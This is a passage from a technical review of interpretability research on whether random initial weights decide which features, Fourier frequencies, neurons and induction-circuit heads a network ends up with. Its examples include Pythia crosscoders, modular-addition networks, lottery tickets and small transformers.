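The evidence that features change direction later in training is better. Ge and colleagues found that emergent features keep rotating gradually after step 1,000, when their norms are no longer negligible, but their final directions still resemble the early ones. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed about 50 long-lasting features in each of two Pythia models, using separate SAEs at seven checkpoints and matching their entries by activation pattern. At step 1,000, these features' activation patterns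 already closely resembled the final ones, but their directions were almost unrelated to the final directions.

Removing all 51 of these features from the 160-million-parameter model raised the loss by 0.90 nats. Replacing their final directions with those from step 1,000 raised it by 0.96 nats, so the old directions were of no use to the final network. Some of the difference between the old and final directions may come from the SAEs, which trained for only 4,000 steps each, but SAEs trained in the same way at later checkpoints gave directions closer to the final ones. This is good evidence that a feature's direction can change after its activation pattern has largely settled.

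### From token detectors to grammatical features

A decoder norm measures how strongly a checkpoint encodes a feature, not how much the network uses it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured use directly in Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They trained crosscoders on small groups of checkpoints. The main Pythia group consisted of checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

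For sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, they calculated

m(x) = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the increase in m when its activation is set to zero. A positive effect means that the feature helped the network prefer the correct verb. To compare checkpoints, they divided the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the sum over all three:

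RelIE_t = |IE_t| / Σ_s |IE_s|

One feature, active on "-ans" in words like "vans", scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the three checkpoints, so its effect was largest at the first. A feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers", scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A preposition feature scored 0.99 at the last checkpoint. In Pythia and OLMo, the influential features shifted from particular tokens and word endings towards grammatical categories, and the shift continued after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, features shared by several languages replaced some that were specific to one.

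Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with gradients and acknowledge that this does not guarantee a causal relationship. The scores also do not measure the size of an effect, so a feature with a tiny effect at only one checkpoint scores 1 there.

Some individual histories are puzzling. A feature for "man" had scores of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. The network may have stopped using it and then started again, but it seems more likely to me that other entries covered the same information at the middle checkpoint.

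In the shift towards grammar, the network could have widened its token detectors into grammatical features, or built grammatical features separately and stopped relying on the detectors. A crosscoder gives similar results in both cases. A detector that becomes active on many more words no longer fits its old entry in the crosscoder's dictionary, so the crosscoder can record this change as one feature disappearing and another forming. These crosscoders also leave out step 0, so they cannot show which token detectors were initial features.

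### The output matrix reorganises early

A model's predictions also depend on the unembedding matrix, which converts the last layer's activation into a score for each token. Each token v has its own row w_v, and its score is h · w_v, where h is the activation. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The model may therefore start giving the right answer because the activation has changed, the unembedding row has changed, or both. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separate these contributions in *Learning to Read Out*. They fitted crosscoders to the rows of the unembedding matrix at 32 checkpoints instead of to activations, so these dictionaries describe groups of tokens whose rows share a direction.

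In all three Pythia sizes that He and colleagues studied, the matrix changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600, and word categories appeared in it at around the same time. For the 160-million-parameter model, they trained classifiers to recognise 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from the matrix's rows, and tested each classifier on tokens it had not trained on. Median accuracy rose from 0.499 at step 0, about the 0.5 expected from guessing, to 0.874 at the end of training. All 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000. The rows therefore gained a structure that random rows don't have, although the test can't rule out that something at step 0 influenced where the categories ended up.

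These results suggest that the network learns more than word frequencies before it learns features. The unembedding matrix was already acquiring word categories when few new features had appeared in the middle-layer crosscoders. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a classifier using the last layer could also tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether a subject was singular or plural, even for nouns it had not trained on. The model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance at that point, so information can evidently become available before the model's output reflects it.

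He and colleagues also grouped the features by the shape of their norm curves. The table shows how the proportion of features in each group varied with the sparsity weight λ, for dictionaries with 8,192 entries fitted to the same 160-million-parameter run.

| λ | Strong early, then decaying | Strong throughout | Emerging late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | under 1% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
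| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

(The two larger values also came with an extra loss term for unused features.) The share of features that decay early also depends on the choice of checkpoints. In the one-billion-parameter model, it fell from 24.1% to 0.02% when He and colleagues fitted a new dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256.

These proportions are for the unembedding matrix, and those for activations might be more stable. Still, they are a reason not to treat a count of initial and emergent dictionary entries as a count of features in the network. The timing is more reliable, because the main reorganisation fell between steps 512 and 1,600 in 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries.

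### Why a late rise does not rule out a precursor

Ge and colleagues' emergent features are good candidates for formation, but nobody has tested whether measurements at step 0 could have predicted them. A decoder norm near zero is weaker evidence than such a test would provide. Ge and colleagues did find that features with smaller decoder norms were usually harder to read. For a crosscoder with 6,144 entries, they trained linear classifiers to tell from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The correlation between classifier error and decoder norm averaged −0.867.

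However, a correlation doesn't depend on the absolute level of either quantity, so a classifier could do better than guessing at step 0 and still give the same correlation. It could do so even if the network contained no concept. For example, suppose 100 plural nouns have random embeddings of length 1 in 768 dimensions. At step 0, the dot product of the sum of these embeddings with any one of them is about 1, and with any other token's embedding about 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.36 in both cases. A classifier can therefore learn a list of plurals from random embeddings, but it will fail on plurals that are not on the list, so testing on new words is essential.

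Crosscoders can also assign a near-zero norm to a feature that a model does encode. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that many features that seemed exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were also present in the base model. In some cases the sparsity penalty had pushed a weak contribution to zero, and in others different dictionary entries already represented the information. The same can happen at step 0, where the feature for the token "dogs" can reconstruct that token's embedding by itself, which leaves nothing for a plural feature to add.

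Minder and colleagues used a penalty that grows in proportion to each contribution, whereas the penalty in Ge and colleagues' crosscoders levels off. For small contributions the two behave alike. If the true contribution has length s, a crosscoder that reconstructs it with length c pays roughly

(s − c)² + λc

The best choice is c = s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. With Ge and colleagues' setting of λ = 0.3, the penalty would set contributions shorter than 0.15 to zero. The average activation length is about 28, so the penalty should not hide a sizeable precursor.

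It could still hide a difference that matters for selection. If the output vectors of the 3,072 neurons in one of the small model's MLP layers point in random directions, each neuron contributes about 1/55 of the length of the layer's output. Even if this output were as long as the whole activation, one neuron would add about 0.5, and being a tenth more active on plural nouns than on other words would make a difference of only 0.05. Training might amplify that neuron into a plural detector, but the crosscoder would show a norm near zero until the difference had grown.

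Stecher and colleagues found possible precursors. About 35% of the long-lasting features in the 160-million-parameter model, and 31% in the 410-million-parameter model, were already weakly active at step 0. But many of these features in the early layers track word forms and boundaries between characters, which depend largely on the current token. Any random transformer encodes that token, so checking these matches also requires comparing runs with different initial weights.

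A classifier could also predict, from activation patterns at step 1,000, which features would last. Given one feature that lasted and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. But 37 of the 51 long-lasting features in the smaller model already existed by then. The result shows that the first thousand steps fix much of what follows, but it does not show that differences in the random weights decided which features appeared during those steps.

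## How small initial differences select features in small networks

To show that training selects among candidate features, a researcher has to list the candidates at step 0, measure how they differ, and test whether the differences determine which ones grow. Nobody has such a list for a language model, but in a few small networks the task determines what the candidates are. These networks provide the best evidence that selection happens.

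### How a small lead can grow

Whether a small initial difference matters depends on the law of growth. Suppose two candidates start with strengths of 0.11 and 0.10. If each grows in proportion to its strength, du/dt = u, the first always stays 1.1 times as strong as the second. If growth is proportional to the square of the strength, du/dt = u², then

u(t) = u(0) / (1 − u(0)·t)

At t = 9, the first candidate has reached 0.11/0.01 = 11 and the second 0.10/0.10 = 1, so the lead has grown from 10% to a factor of 11.

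Proportional growth can also magnify a lead if the candidates grow at different rates. If one follows du/dt = u and the other du/dt = 0.9u, the ratio of the first to the second grows tenfold by t = 23.

Both laws occur in networks with one hidden layer, because a neuron's effect on the output depends on the product of its input and output weights. Larger output weights produce larger gradients on the input weights, and vice versa, so each set speeds up the other's growth. While the weights are small, a ReLU neuron grows roughly exponentially, and a neuron that squares its input grows roughly as du/dt = u².

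### Modular addition and its frequencies

Modular addition, one of the tasks Zhong and Andreas gave their frozen-layer networks, means finding the remainder when a sum is divided by p. With p = 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. Fully trained networks often place the numbers around circles too. A circle of frequency k puts the number t at the angle 2πkt/p. The numbers are in order around the circle at frequency 1, but at frequency 2 with p = 7, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Adding two numbers still corresponds to adding their angles, so this circle suits the task equally well.

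Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same circle, so an odd prime p has (p − 1)/2 different frequencies, which is 29 for p = 59.

These frequencies are the only candidates. The Fourier transform expresses any list of p numbers as a constant plus one wave for each frequency, so random weights contain every frequency to some degree. Their presence doesn't mean that a random network can add.

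The task doesn't favour any frequency. If p is prime, multiplying every number by the same constant turns one frequency into another and leaves the addition table unchanged. When a network trained on the whole table learns some frequencies and not others, the cause must therefore be its initial weights or some other randomness in training.

### Which frequencies survive

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on modular addition with p = 59. Each number has a trainable 128-dimensional embedding. The network joins the embeddings of the two inputs and passes them through an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They trained on 80% of the number pairs using AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and set the weight decay to a high value of 0.5.

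They measured how strongly the embeddings contain frequency k by its signal, ‖F_k‖², where

F_k = Σ_n e^(−2πikn/p) E_n

and E_n is the embedding of the number n. At step 0 the 29 signals are much alike. For normally distributed embeddings of this size, they should typically differ from their mean by only about 9%. After training, three to five frequencies still have large signals, and the others have fallen almost to zero.

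To test whether the initial signal matters, Ding and colleagues drew ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new MLP weights and a new data split every time. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85. The outcome of a single run is harder to predict, because a frequency with a large initial signal sometimes disappears. Outcomes also differ among the 50 runs from one embedding, so the MLP weights or the data split must matter too.

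To test whether the correlation was causal, they also took a random embedding, enlarged or shrank one arbitrary frequency, left the others alone, and trained the network. The frequency survived almost every time if its signal started far above the rest, and rarely if it started far below. The initial difference therefore causes the outcome, which is the main requirement for selection.

A more extreme intervention reduced the signals of all but two frequencies in the embedding to nearly zero. The stronger of the two always survived, and the weaker one survived more often when its signal was larger. The network sometimes also revived one of the suppressed frequencies. Ding and colleagues don't explain why, but the MLP weights were still random and may have been biased towards those frequencies from the start. A researcher who measured only the embedding would have to class the revived frequencies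 as cases of formation.

Early growth also helps to predict survival. Weight decay makes all the signals shrink at first, and the frequencies that shrank least over the first four steps survived more often. A linear classifier that used the signal and its rate of change at step 4 separated surviving from disappearing frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. However, when three to five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that every frequency will disappear is correct for 83% to 90% of them, so the classifier's accuracy is only informative if its data contained similar numbers of both kinds.

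The number of frequencies that survive depends on the resources available. It rose as Ding and colleagues widened the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions, and fell as they increased the weight decay. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed on new pairs.

Frequencies also work together to lower the loss. When the team removed all but one circle from a trained network, its loss stayed high, but keeping three circles brought it close to zero. The team could describe the signals over the first 1,000 steps with a linear equation, dx/dt = Ax + b, in which some frequencies promote each other's growth and others hinder it. Whether a frequency survives can therefore depend on which others are strong, so ranking the candidates one by one may not be enough to predict which survive.

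In a last experiment, the team returned to an initial embedding and kept only the two frequencies that had ended up strongest in an earlier run. The network learned the task faster from these two than from the full embedding. It struggled with two randomly chosen frequencies and ended with at least three. So the frequencies that survived suited this initialisation. But the team identified the best pair by training the network first, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have picked it at step 0.

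### Why one frequency takes over a neuron

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the competition from the equations of training. The network has a single hidden layer of 512 neurons and no learned embedding. It adds modulo p = 23, which gives 11 frequencies. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one per number and shared by both inputs, and 23 output weights, one per possible answer. The main experiments use ReLU neurons, and the proofs use neurons that square their input. In both cases the training set is all 529 input pairs.

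The Fourier transform splits a neuron's weights into waves. At frequency k, the input weights form a wave of size α with phase φ, and the output weights form a wave of size β with phase ψ. (The phase states how far a wave is shifted.) When the neuron squares the sum of its two input weights, the result contains

cos(2πk(x + y)/p + 2φ)

This wave depends on the sum of the two inputs x and y. The neuron raises the score of the right answer most when its output wave has the same shift, which requires ψ = 2φ. The difference D = 2φ − ψ measures the misalignment.

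While all the weights are small, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, and the neurons hardly affect one another's gradients. Waves of different frequencies are also orthogonal over the full table, so each frequency in each neuron develops by itself:

dα/dt ≈ 2p·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p·α²·cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p·(4β − α²/β)·sin D

A well-aligned frequency has cos D close to 1, so both of its waves grow. A frequency more than 90 degrees out of alignment shrinks at first, while it moves towards alignment according to the third equation. Larger output waves also align faster. If D = 0 and α = √2·β, the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². This is the law du/dt = u² from the example above, with u = 2pβ.

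He and colleagues prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest initial misalignment will dominate with high probability. Misalignment can be calculated from the initial weights, so it is possible to predict the dominant frequency before training, whereas a random guess would be right one time in 11.

The proof requires squaring neurons, a small initialisation and equal initial sizes across frequencies. In ordinary random weights the sizes also differ, so a large but poorly aligned frequency competes with smaller, better-aligned ones. In simulations of such cases, frequencies grow faster if they start larger or less misaligned.

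In the ReLU network, each of the 512 neurons ended with a single frequency, and together they covered all 11, with about 47 neurons per frequency. The initial weights determined which neurons carried which frequency, but a wide enough network will contain all 11 whatever its weight seed. In Ding and colleagues' networks, by contrast, most frequencies disappeared, so selection determined which ones remained.

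The strong weight decay and the shared embedding probably explain the difference. When a network has the capacity, keeping more frequencies lowers its loss. In hand-built networks of 128 neurons with the same weight scale, He and colleagues found an average loss of 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and practically zero with all 11.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the same team's work from modular addition to finite groups, which are sets of operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations of a cube. Each group has its own equivalent of frequencies. The paper proves that in a two-layer network every neuron almost surely ends with only one of these, apart from its mirror image. If the order of the operations makes no difference, as in addition, each neuron keeps the one that was dominant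 in it at the start.

Both analyses use Fourier waves because earlier work had found them in trained networks. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derive them from the statistics of the training data, for a network that has separate input weights for the two numbers. They get the same kind of independent growth, with an additional term for weight decay. In the simplified law this term gives

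du/dt = u² − λu

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. A candidate grows only if it starts above λ. With λ = 0.105, the candidate that starts at 0.11 grows and the one at 0.10 dies out, so weight decay can turn a small difference in size into a difference between presence and absence. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were each dominated by one frequency.

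The initial weights strongly influence which frequencies these networks learn, partly because all the frequencies are equally useful for the task. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) removes this symmetry by encoding the numbers with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network then learns the strongest frequency first, so the data determines the order. The learning rule, which converts gradients into weight changes, also affects which frequencies the network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks with p = 31 spread their reliance over more frequencies under a modified rule than under the standard one.

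### Neurons in a race

Whole neurons can also compete. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) analyses a two-class classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The main experiment uses 250 neurons and small greyscale photographs, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other.

The gradient defines a target direction for each neuron's input weights. Early in training, the network is about equally wrong on all the images, so the target is the sum of the images that activate the neuron from the class its output weights favour, minus the sum of those from the other class. The output weights come to favour the class that activates the neuron more strongly.

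Pinson describes three processes. In *alignment*, the neuron's weights turn towards the target direction but hardly grow. *Unlocking* begins as the neuron gets close. Let δ be the remaining angle, a the product of the lengths of the neuron's input and output weight vectors, and g the length of the target vector. As long as the errors stay about the same,

da/dt ∝ g·cos(δ)·a

A neuron that is well aligned with its target grows exponentially, while one at right angles to it does not grow. In the time a perfectly aligned neuron takes to grow by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, a neuron with a cosine of 0.9 grows by a factor of e^9 and one with a cosine of 0.6 by a factor of e^6. If these last two started at the same size, the better-aligned one ends up about 20 times larger.

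The third process, *racing*, keeps the slower neurons small. Neurons with the same target are active on much the same images. The first ones to grow reduce the error on those images, which reduces the gradient for all the others. Under exponential growth alone, the slower neurons would fall further behind in relative size but would still eventually become large.

This gives the lottery ticket conjecture a possible mechanism, in which a neuron's winning ticket is a small initial angle to its target. Pinson plots the angle at step 0 against the final size a and concludes that the angle predicts "to a large degree" which neurons end up large, but gives no correlation coefficient. The angle at step 500, before the loss has fallen, predicts the final sizes much better.

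Pinson also explains why a prediction from step 0 can't be perfect. The target depends on which images activate the neuron, and this set changes as the neuron turns. Groups of neurons with different targets learn at different speeds, so an early measurement can miss a group that hasn't started growing. Once the loss falls, the targets move, and a neuron that started with a poor angle may become well aligned.

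The clearest results come from experiments with only 200 images and unusually small initial weights. The exponential pattern was weaker with weights of a more conventional size and even weaker with 2,000 images, although early angles still predicted final sizes. Selection by initial angle may therefore be less pronounced in ordinary training. Pinson also didn't test whether changing a neuron's angle changes the outcome, so the causal claim depends on the derivation, which assumes small weights and targets that stay fixed for a time.

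### Sign codes in a network for Boolean formulas

Modular addition and two-class sorting have few kinds of feature, but *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies a network that has to pack many features into few neurons. Given a list of true and false values, the network computes whether a formula is true. The formula consists of clauses of four variables each, such as "A and B and C and D", and is true if at least one clause is true.

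A first matrix C₀ mixes the inputs, a second matrix W₁ feeds the mixture into a layer of ReLU neurons, and a third layer gives the answer. Because of the mixing, W₁ looks disordered even after training, but the product W₁C₀ gives each neuron's effective weight on every input variable. A researcher can therefore examine any neuron's effective weights on the four variables of any clause. Bebchuk and Shavit call each pair of a neuron and a clause a location; this report uses the term "site".

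After training, many sites have one of two sign patterns, or codes:

- **Four positive weights.** This code occurs on neurons that push the output towards "true". The neuron gets its strongest input from the clause when all four variables are true.
- **One positive and three negative weights.** This code occurs on neurons that push towards "false". The neuron gets its strongest input when one variable is true and the other three are false, which is evidence against the clause.

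The distance of a site from a code is the number of its weights that have the wrong sign. A weight must exceed a small threshold to count as having the right sign. We can measure this distance at step 0, so every site is a candidate whose starting distance is known.

In a network with 32 neurons and all its weights, 39% of all sites were within one sign error of a suitable code at step 0. Of the sites that held a code after training, 59% had started that close. If both percentages use the same measure of distance, a site that started close was about 2.3 times as likely to end up with a code as one that started further away.

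Many sites start close to a code by chance. Without the threshold, four random signs are within one error of the all-positive code in 5 of 16 cases, and within one error of at least one of the four mixed codes in 11 of 16. The 39% is therefore an average over two kinds of neuron with very different rates, and part of the gap could arise if the trained network has more codes of one kind. Bebchuk and Shavit plot the two kinds separately for pruned networks, and for both kinds, the sites that eventually hold a code start closer to one.

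The other 41% of codes developed at sites with at least two wrong signs. These could still be cases of selection rather than formation, because the size of the weights, the gradients and the other codes on the same neuron might also help predict the outcome. Nobody has tested how well all of these predictors work together with distance. Selection by distance also doesn't explain all of the 59%, because about 39% of the final codes would have started close even if distance had no influence.

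### Crowded neurons and codes that move

Some sites that start close to a code never acquire it. Bebchuk and Shavit found that these failures are concentrated in crowded neurons, which start close to codes for many clauses. The more codes a neuron starts close to, the less likely it is to acquire each one.

Crowding is a problem because it causes interference. Suppose a neuron has the all-positive code for four clauses, with equal weights. One clause with all four variables true then gives the neuron the same input as four clauses with one true variable each, although the formula is true in the first case and may be false in the second. The neuron can't distinguish these cases by itself, so the network does better if it spreads the codes over several neurons. A site's success therefore depends on its neighbours as well as its own signs.

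A code that fails on one neuron can develop on another. In one pruned network, a neuron was on course to have four all-positive codes. Training left it with three and moved the other to a different neuron, changing that feature's carrier but not its function.

Because codes can move between neurons, Bebchuk and Shavit compare networks in two ways, strictly by checking whether the same code appears on the same neuron, and more loosely by checking whether it appears on any neuron. A pruned and retrained network recovers more of the original network's codes under the looser comparison. They conclude that the ticket preserves a family of codes rather than particular neurons. This is plausible, but the looser test is also much easier to pass by chance, since a given code could appear on any of 32 neurons.

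### What a ticket adds to the initial weights

Bebchuk and Shavit also applied the lottery ticket procedure to this network, with 32 neurons and 512 weights in W₁. They kept the half of those weights ranked most important by their pruning score. The random mask in the table also keeps half of the weights, and the unpruned 16-neuron network has as many weights as remain after pruning. "Close" means within one sign error when the final round of training began. The results are averages over five seeds and three kinds of mixing matrix.

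| Network | Weights in W₁ | Accuracy | All sites that start close | Eventual code sites that start close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, unpruned | 256 | 0.707 | 38% | 61% |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 0.736 | 37% | 55% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to step 0 | 256 | 0.767 | 37% | 69% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 0.769 | 39% | 79% |
| 32 neurons, unpruned | 512 | 0.771 | 39% | 59% |

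The ticket had half the weights of the unpruned 32-neuron network and nearly matched its accuracy. The ticket's accuracy was 0.031 higher than the random mask's, a difference of about three standard errors. The ticket and the random mask left the same share of sites close to a code, but in the ticket the close sites were more often the ones that ended up with codes. The ticket also reproduced 53% of the unpruned network's codes on the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random mask.

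The 69% is still weak evidence about the original random network, because the mask comes from trained weights and changes the features when applied. Each effective weight is a sum over many entries of W₁, so deleting some entries can flip its sign. In an example with a quarter of the weights kept, applying the mask to the initial values gave an accuracy of 0.856 before any retraining, so the mask contains part of what training learned, as supermasks do. Retraining raised the accuracy to 0.963, close to the original network's 0.978. Only the comparison of 59% with 39% describes the intact network at step 0.

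The initial values matter too. When Bebchuk and Shavit applied the mask to newly drawn random weights, it lost part of its advantage over other masks.

They also built masks without using the final weights, which is closer to a real prediction. One rule ranks sites by their distance from a code and keeps the weights that support the best-ranked sites. Other rules also use how far a site has moved towards a code in the first epochs of training. In most comparisons, these rules led to higher accuracy and more exact codes than methods that score weights or gradients directly. They were only slightly more accurate than keeping the largest weights at the same checkpoint.

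In networks with 128 or 256 neurons, all the rules led to nearly perfect accuracy. A wide network has so many possible carriers for each code that the choice among them matters much less.

Bebchuk and Shavit caution that their result may not generalise, comparing it to a cancer cure that works in mice. They do not expect the same sign codes in other architectures, but they expect pruning to create a new starting state in feature space there too, and training to then develop some of that state's near-codes. Testing this in larger networks would require a learned dictionary of features, because no formula lists the features of those networks.

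### Would selection work the same way in a language model?

These results carry over to language models only if researchers can list the candidate features, some candidates have a measurable advantage at step 0, and the candidates compete for limited capacity.

Listing the candidate features is the hardest part. English has no ready-made list of them, like a set of frequencies or clauses, and the usual substitute, an SAE's dictionary, differs from seed to seed and is especially unstable at step 0. Training the SAE also selects among its entries. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) scores each entry by how consistently the tokens that activate it most strongly belong to one part of speech. The ranking after 5% of the SAE's training already had a correlation of 0.41 with the final ranking. If an early entry turns into a clean feature, the SAE's training may be part of the cause, as well as the transformer's.

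It makes sense to ask which of the 3,072 neurons in a layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model becomes the plural detector, provided that a single neuron does most of the detecting. If the detector is a direction spread over hundreds of neurons, there is no comparable list of candidates.

Some neurons probably start with a measurable advantage. In a simplified layer that reads random embeddings directly, a neuron's average input over 100 plural nouns varies between neurons by about a tenth of the spread for single tokens. Among 3,072 neurons, the largest such average should be about 0.35 of that spread, which gives that neuron a real lead, but only for those 100 nouns.

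A neuron's initial lead may also disappear before it matters, since most features in Pythia's middle layers appear only after about step 1,000. By the time training starts to favour a plural detector, the weights may have moved enough to put a different neuron ahead. Pinson's moving targets raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

Competition for capacity is plausible in language models because they represent many features in superposition, which resembles the crowding in the Boolean network. However, their optimiser could make a small initial lead matter less. In the extreme case, Adam's rescaling makes every weight move at the same speed whatever the size of its gradient. Candidates that start at 0.11 and 0.10 would then reach 9.11 and 9.10 at t = 9, still only 0.01 apart.

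Selection still occurs with Adam, since Ding and colleagues and He and colleagues both observed it with AdamW. But the neurons in He and colleagues' network ended with weights of similar size, whereas Pinson's network, trained using ordinary gradient descent with momentum, had a few neurons with large weights and many with small ones. The tasks also differed, but the contrast suggests that Adam weakens competition between neurons more than it weakens competition between frequencies within a neuron.

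Language also lacks the symmetry of modular addition, because some features are far more useful than others. Stecher and colleagues suggest that the training text may select features early on. Features active in many contexts receive gradients from more positions and are less likely to disappear. In that case, the text would largely determine which features a model acquires, much as the strengths of the input waves determined the order in *Alternating Gradient Flows*.

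The text can't favour one neuron over another in the same way, because all the neurons in a layer have the same connections and differ at step 0 only in their random weights. So initial differences are more likely to influence which neurons carry a feature than whether the model has it at all, as in the modular-addition network that learned all 11 frequencies.

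## Whether initial weights fix where and when attention circuits form

A language model's attention heads are easy to list, though nobody has a list of its candidate features. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads. Some heads perform a task that is easy to score, so researchers can train a model several times and check whether the same head performs it each time. The best-studied case is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence and needs at least two heads in different layers.

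### How the circuit completes "a b c a b"

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces the circuit on the sequence "a b c a b", where the next token should be "c" because "c" followed "b" the first time.

In a sequence that contains "b c" and later ends in "b", a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it. At "c", it attends to "b" and adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "preceded by b". At the final "b", the query of an induction head in a later layer matches keys that encode "preceded by b", so the head attends to "c" and copies that token to the output. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on random strings.

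Neither head can do this alone. Without the previous-token head, the keys contain no information about preceding tokens. The final "b" could still attend to the earlier "b", but copying from there would predict "b" again. Without the induction head, the information that "b" came before "c" stays at the position of "c". It may help predict the token after "c", since two tokens give more information than one, but it can't help at the final "b".

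The circuit also depends on the first layer. A head that attends purely by position needs a vector that is the same at every position, and in an English-trained model the first MLP layer supplied it. When Fittschen and colleagues set that layer's output to zero, one previous-token head's average attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and an induction head's score fell from 0.70 to 0.03. Replacing the output with its average, which keeps only the constant part, preserved both heads.

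### Why the circuit forms abruptly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each input showed two handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then one of the characters again, and the model had to give that character's label. For a long time the model guessed between the two labels. Then the loss dropped quickly as induction heads formed.

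Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model in which a product has to reach a target. With three single numbers a, b and c and a target of 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent gives

da/dt = (1 − abc)·bc

with matching equations for b and c. While b and c are small, bc is tiny and a hardly grows. If all three start at the same small value u, they grow roughly as du/dt = u², so a small lead can become a large one. A circuit with three interdependent parts is therefore a promising place to look for selection by small initial differences.

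The team identified the parts in the transformer by supplying some steps of the computation from the start of training and letting the network learn the rest. When they supplied everything except the copying step, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. When they supplied only the copying step, a short plateau remained, which largely disappeared when they also supplied the output of the previous-token head. The three parts are therefore writing the previous token into the stream, matching it, and copying the result.

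### Which part of the gradient builds the first half

In "a b c a b", the token after the first "c" is "a", and knowing that "b" came before "c" does not help to predict it. It is not obvious why training would encode this information there at all. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, answer this by splitting the gradient according to the route it takes through the network. For the activation at a given layer and position,

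∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

The direct part runs from that activation to the prediction of the next token. The pre-cached part runs from it to predictions at later positions, whose heads attend back to it. The shared part consists of all routes that do not pass through the activation, but it can still affect what the activation encodes because the same weights process every position.

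The useful signal for the "preceded by b" information at "c" is pre-cached and comes from the final "b". Rofin and colleagues tested how much such a signal matters with a similar two-step task. The first half of each sequence was random, and the second half contained only the tokens that had most often followed "A" in the first half. Two-layer transformers could not learn the task when the team blocked the pre-cached part of the gradient.

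They also measured how much each part contributes to a feature over a whole training run. They first trained a model, found the direction w that encodes the feature, and then repeated the run with the same seed and data order. At each step they calculated how each part of the gradient changed the gap

R = ½ (w·r(x) − w·r*(x))²

where r(x) is the current activation on input x and r*(x) the activation in the finished model.

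In Othello, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. In a transformer trained on Othello games, the direct contribution to the features for these squares was indistinguishable from zero. The pre-cached contribution was positive (95% interval 0.55 to 3.05), and the shared contribution was larger (2.93 to 9.91). This fits the finding that the model represents these squares less well than the others, but still better than chance.

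Grammar depends much less on later positions. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached part raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but left parts of speech and grammatical relations about as easy to read from the activations. A simple plural detector could therefore probably form without any signal from later positions. An induction circuit, however, could not rely on the direct part to form its first half.

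The method requires repeating the training run, which takes too much compute for large models. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead removed SAE features from the finished model and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The ratio between the two effects was more often extreme, in either direction, for features related to code and other formal text. These ratios describe how the finished model uses a feature and may not reflect how the feature arose.

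The previous-token head, which is the first half of the induction circuit, may be easier to learn from ordinary text than from these artificial tasks. In ordinary text, two preceding tokens predict the next one better than a single token does, so a previous-token head can receive a direct gradient before any induction head exists. Consistent with this, previous-token features mostly appear before induction features in Pythia's crosscoders.

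### A race between heads in a small transformer

The best evidence that initial weights determine which attention head becomes strongest also comes from Singh and colleagues. Starting from one set of initial weights, they trained eight copies of their network, each with a different head active in the second layer and the other seven switched off. Every copy learned the task, but the one with head 3 learned it fastest. When all eight heads trained together, head 3 also emerged first and ended up strongest.

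The agreement did not extend to head 1, which was the second strongest in the full network but the third slowest to learn by itself. Singh and colleagues suggest that head 3, once formed, may have helped head 1 to learn. Over five sets of initial weights, heads that learned quickly by themselves mostly became strong in the full network, though the correlation was weaker than for the other measures of head strength. Changing only the order of the training data made little or no difference to the results.

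So in this network the initial weights strongly influence which head becomes strongest. The result shows that some initial difference matters but doesn't identify it, because the team found out how fast each head learns by training it and took no measurement at step 0. Without head 3, the other heads together still reached an accuracy of about 98%, the same as head 3 alone.

### One random body, three training runs

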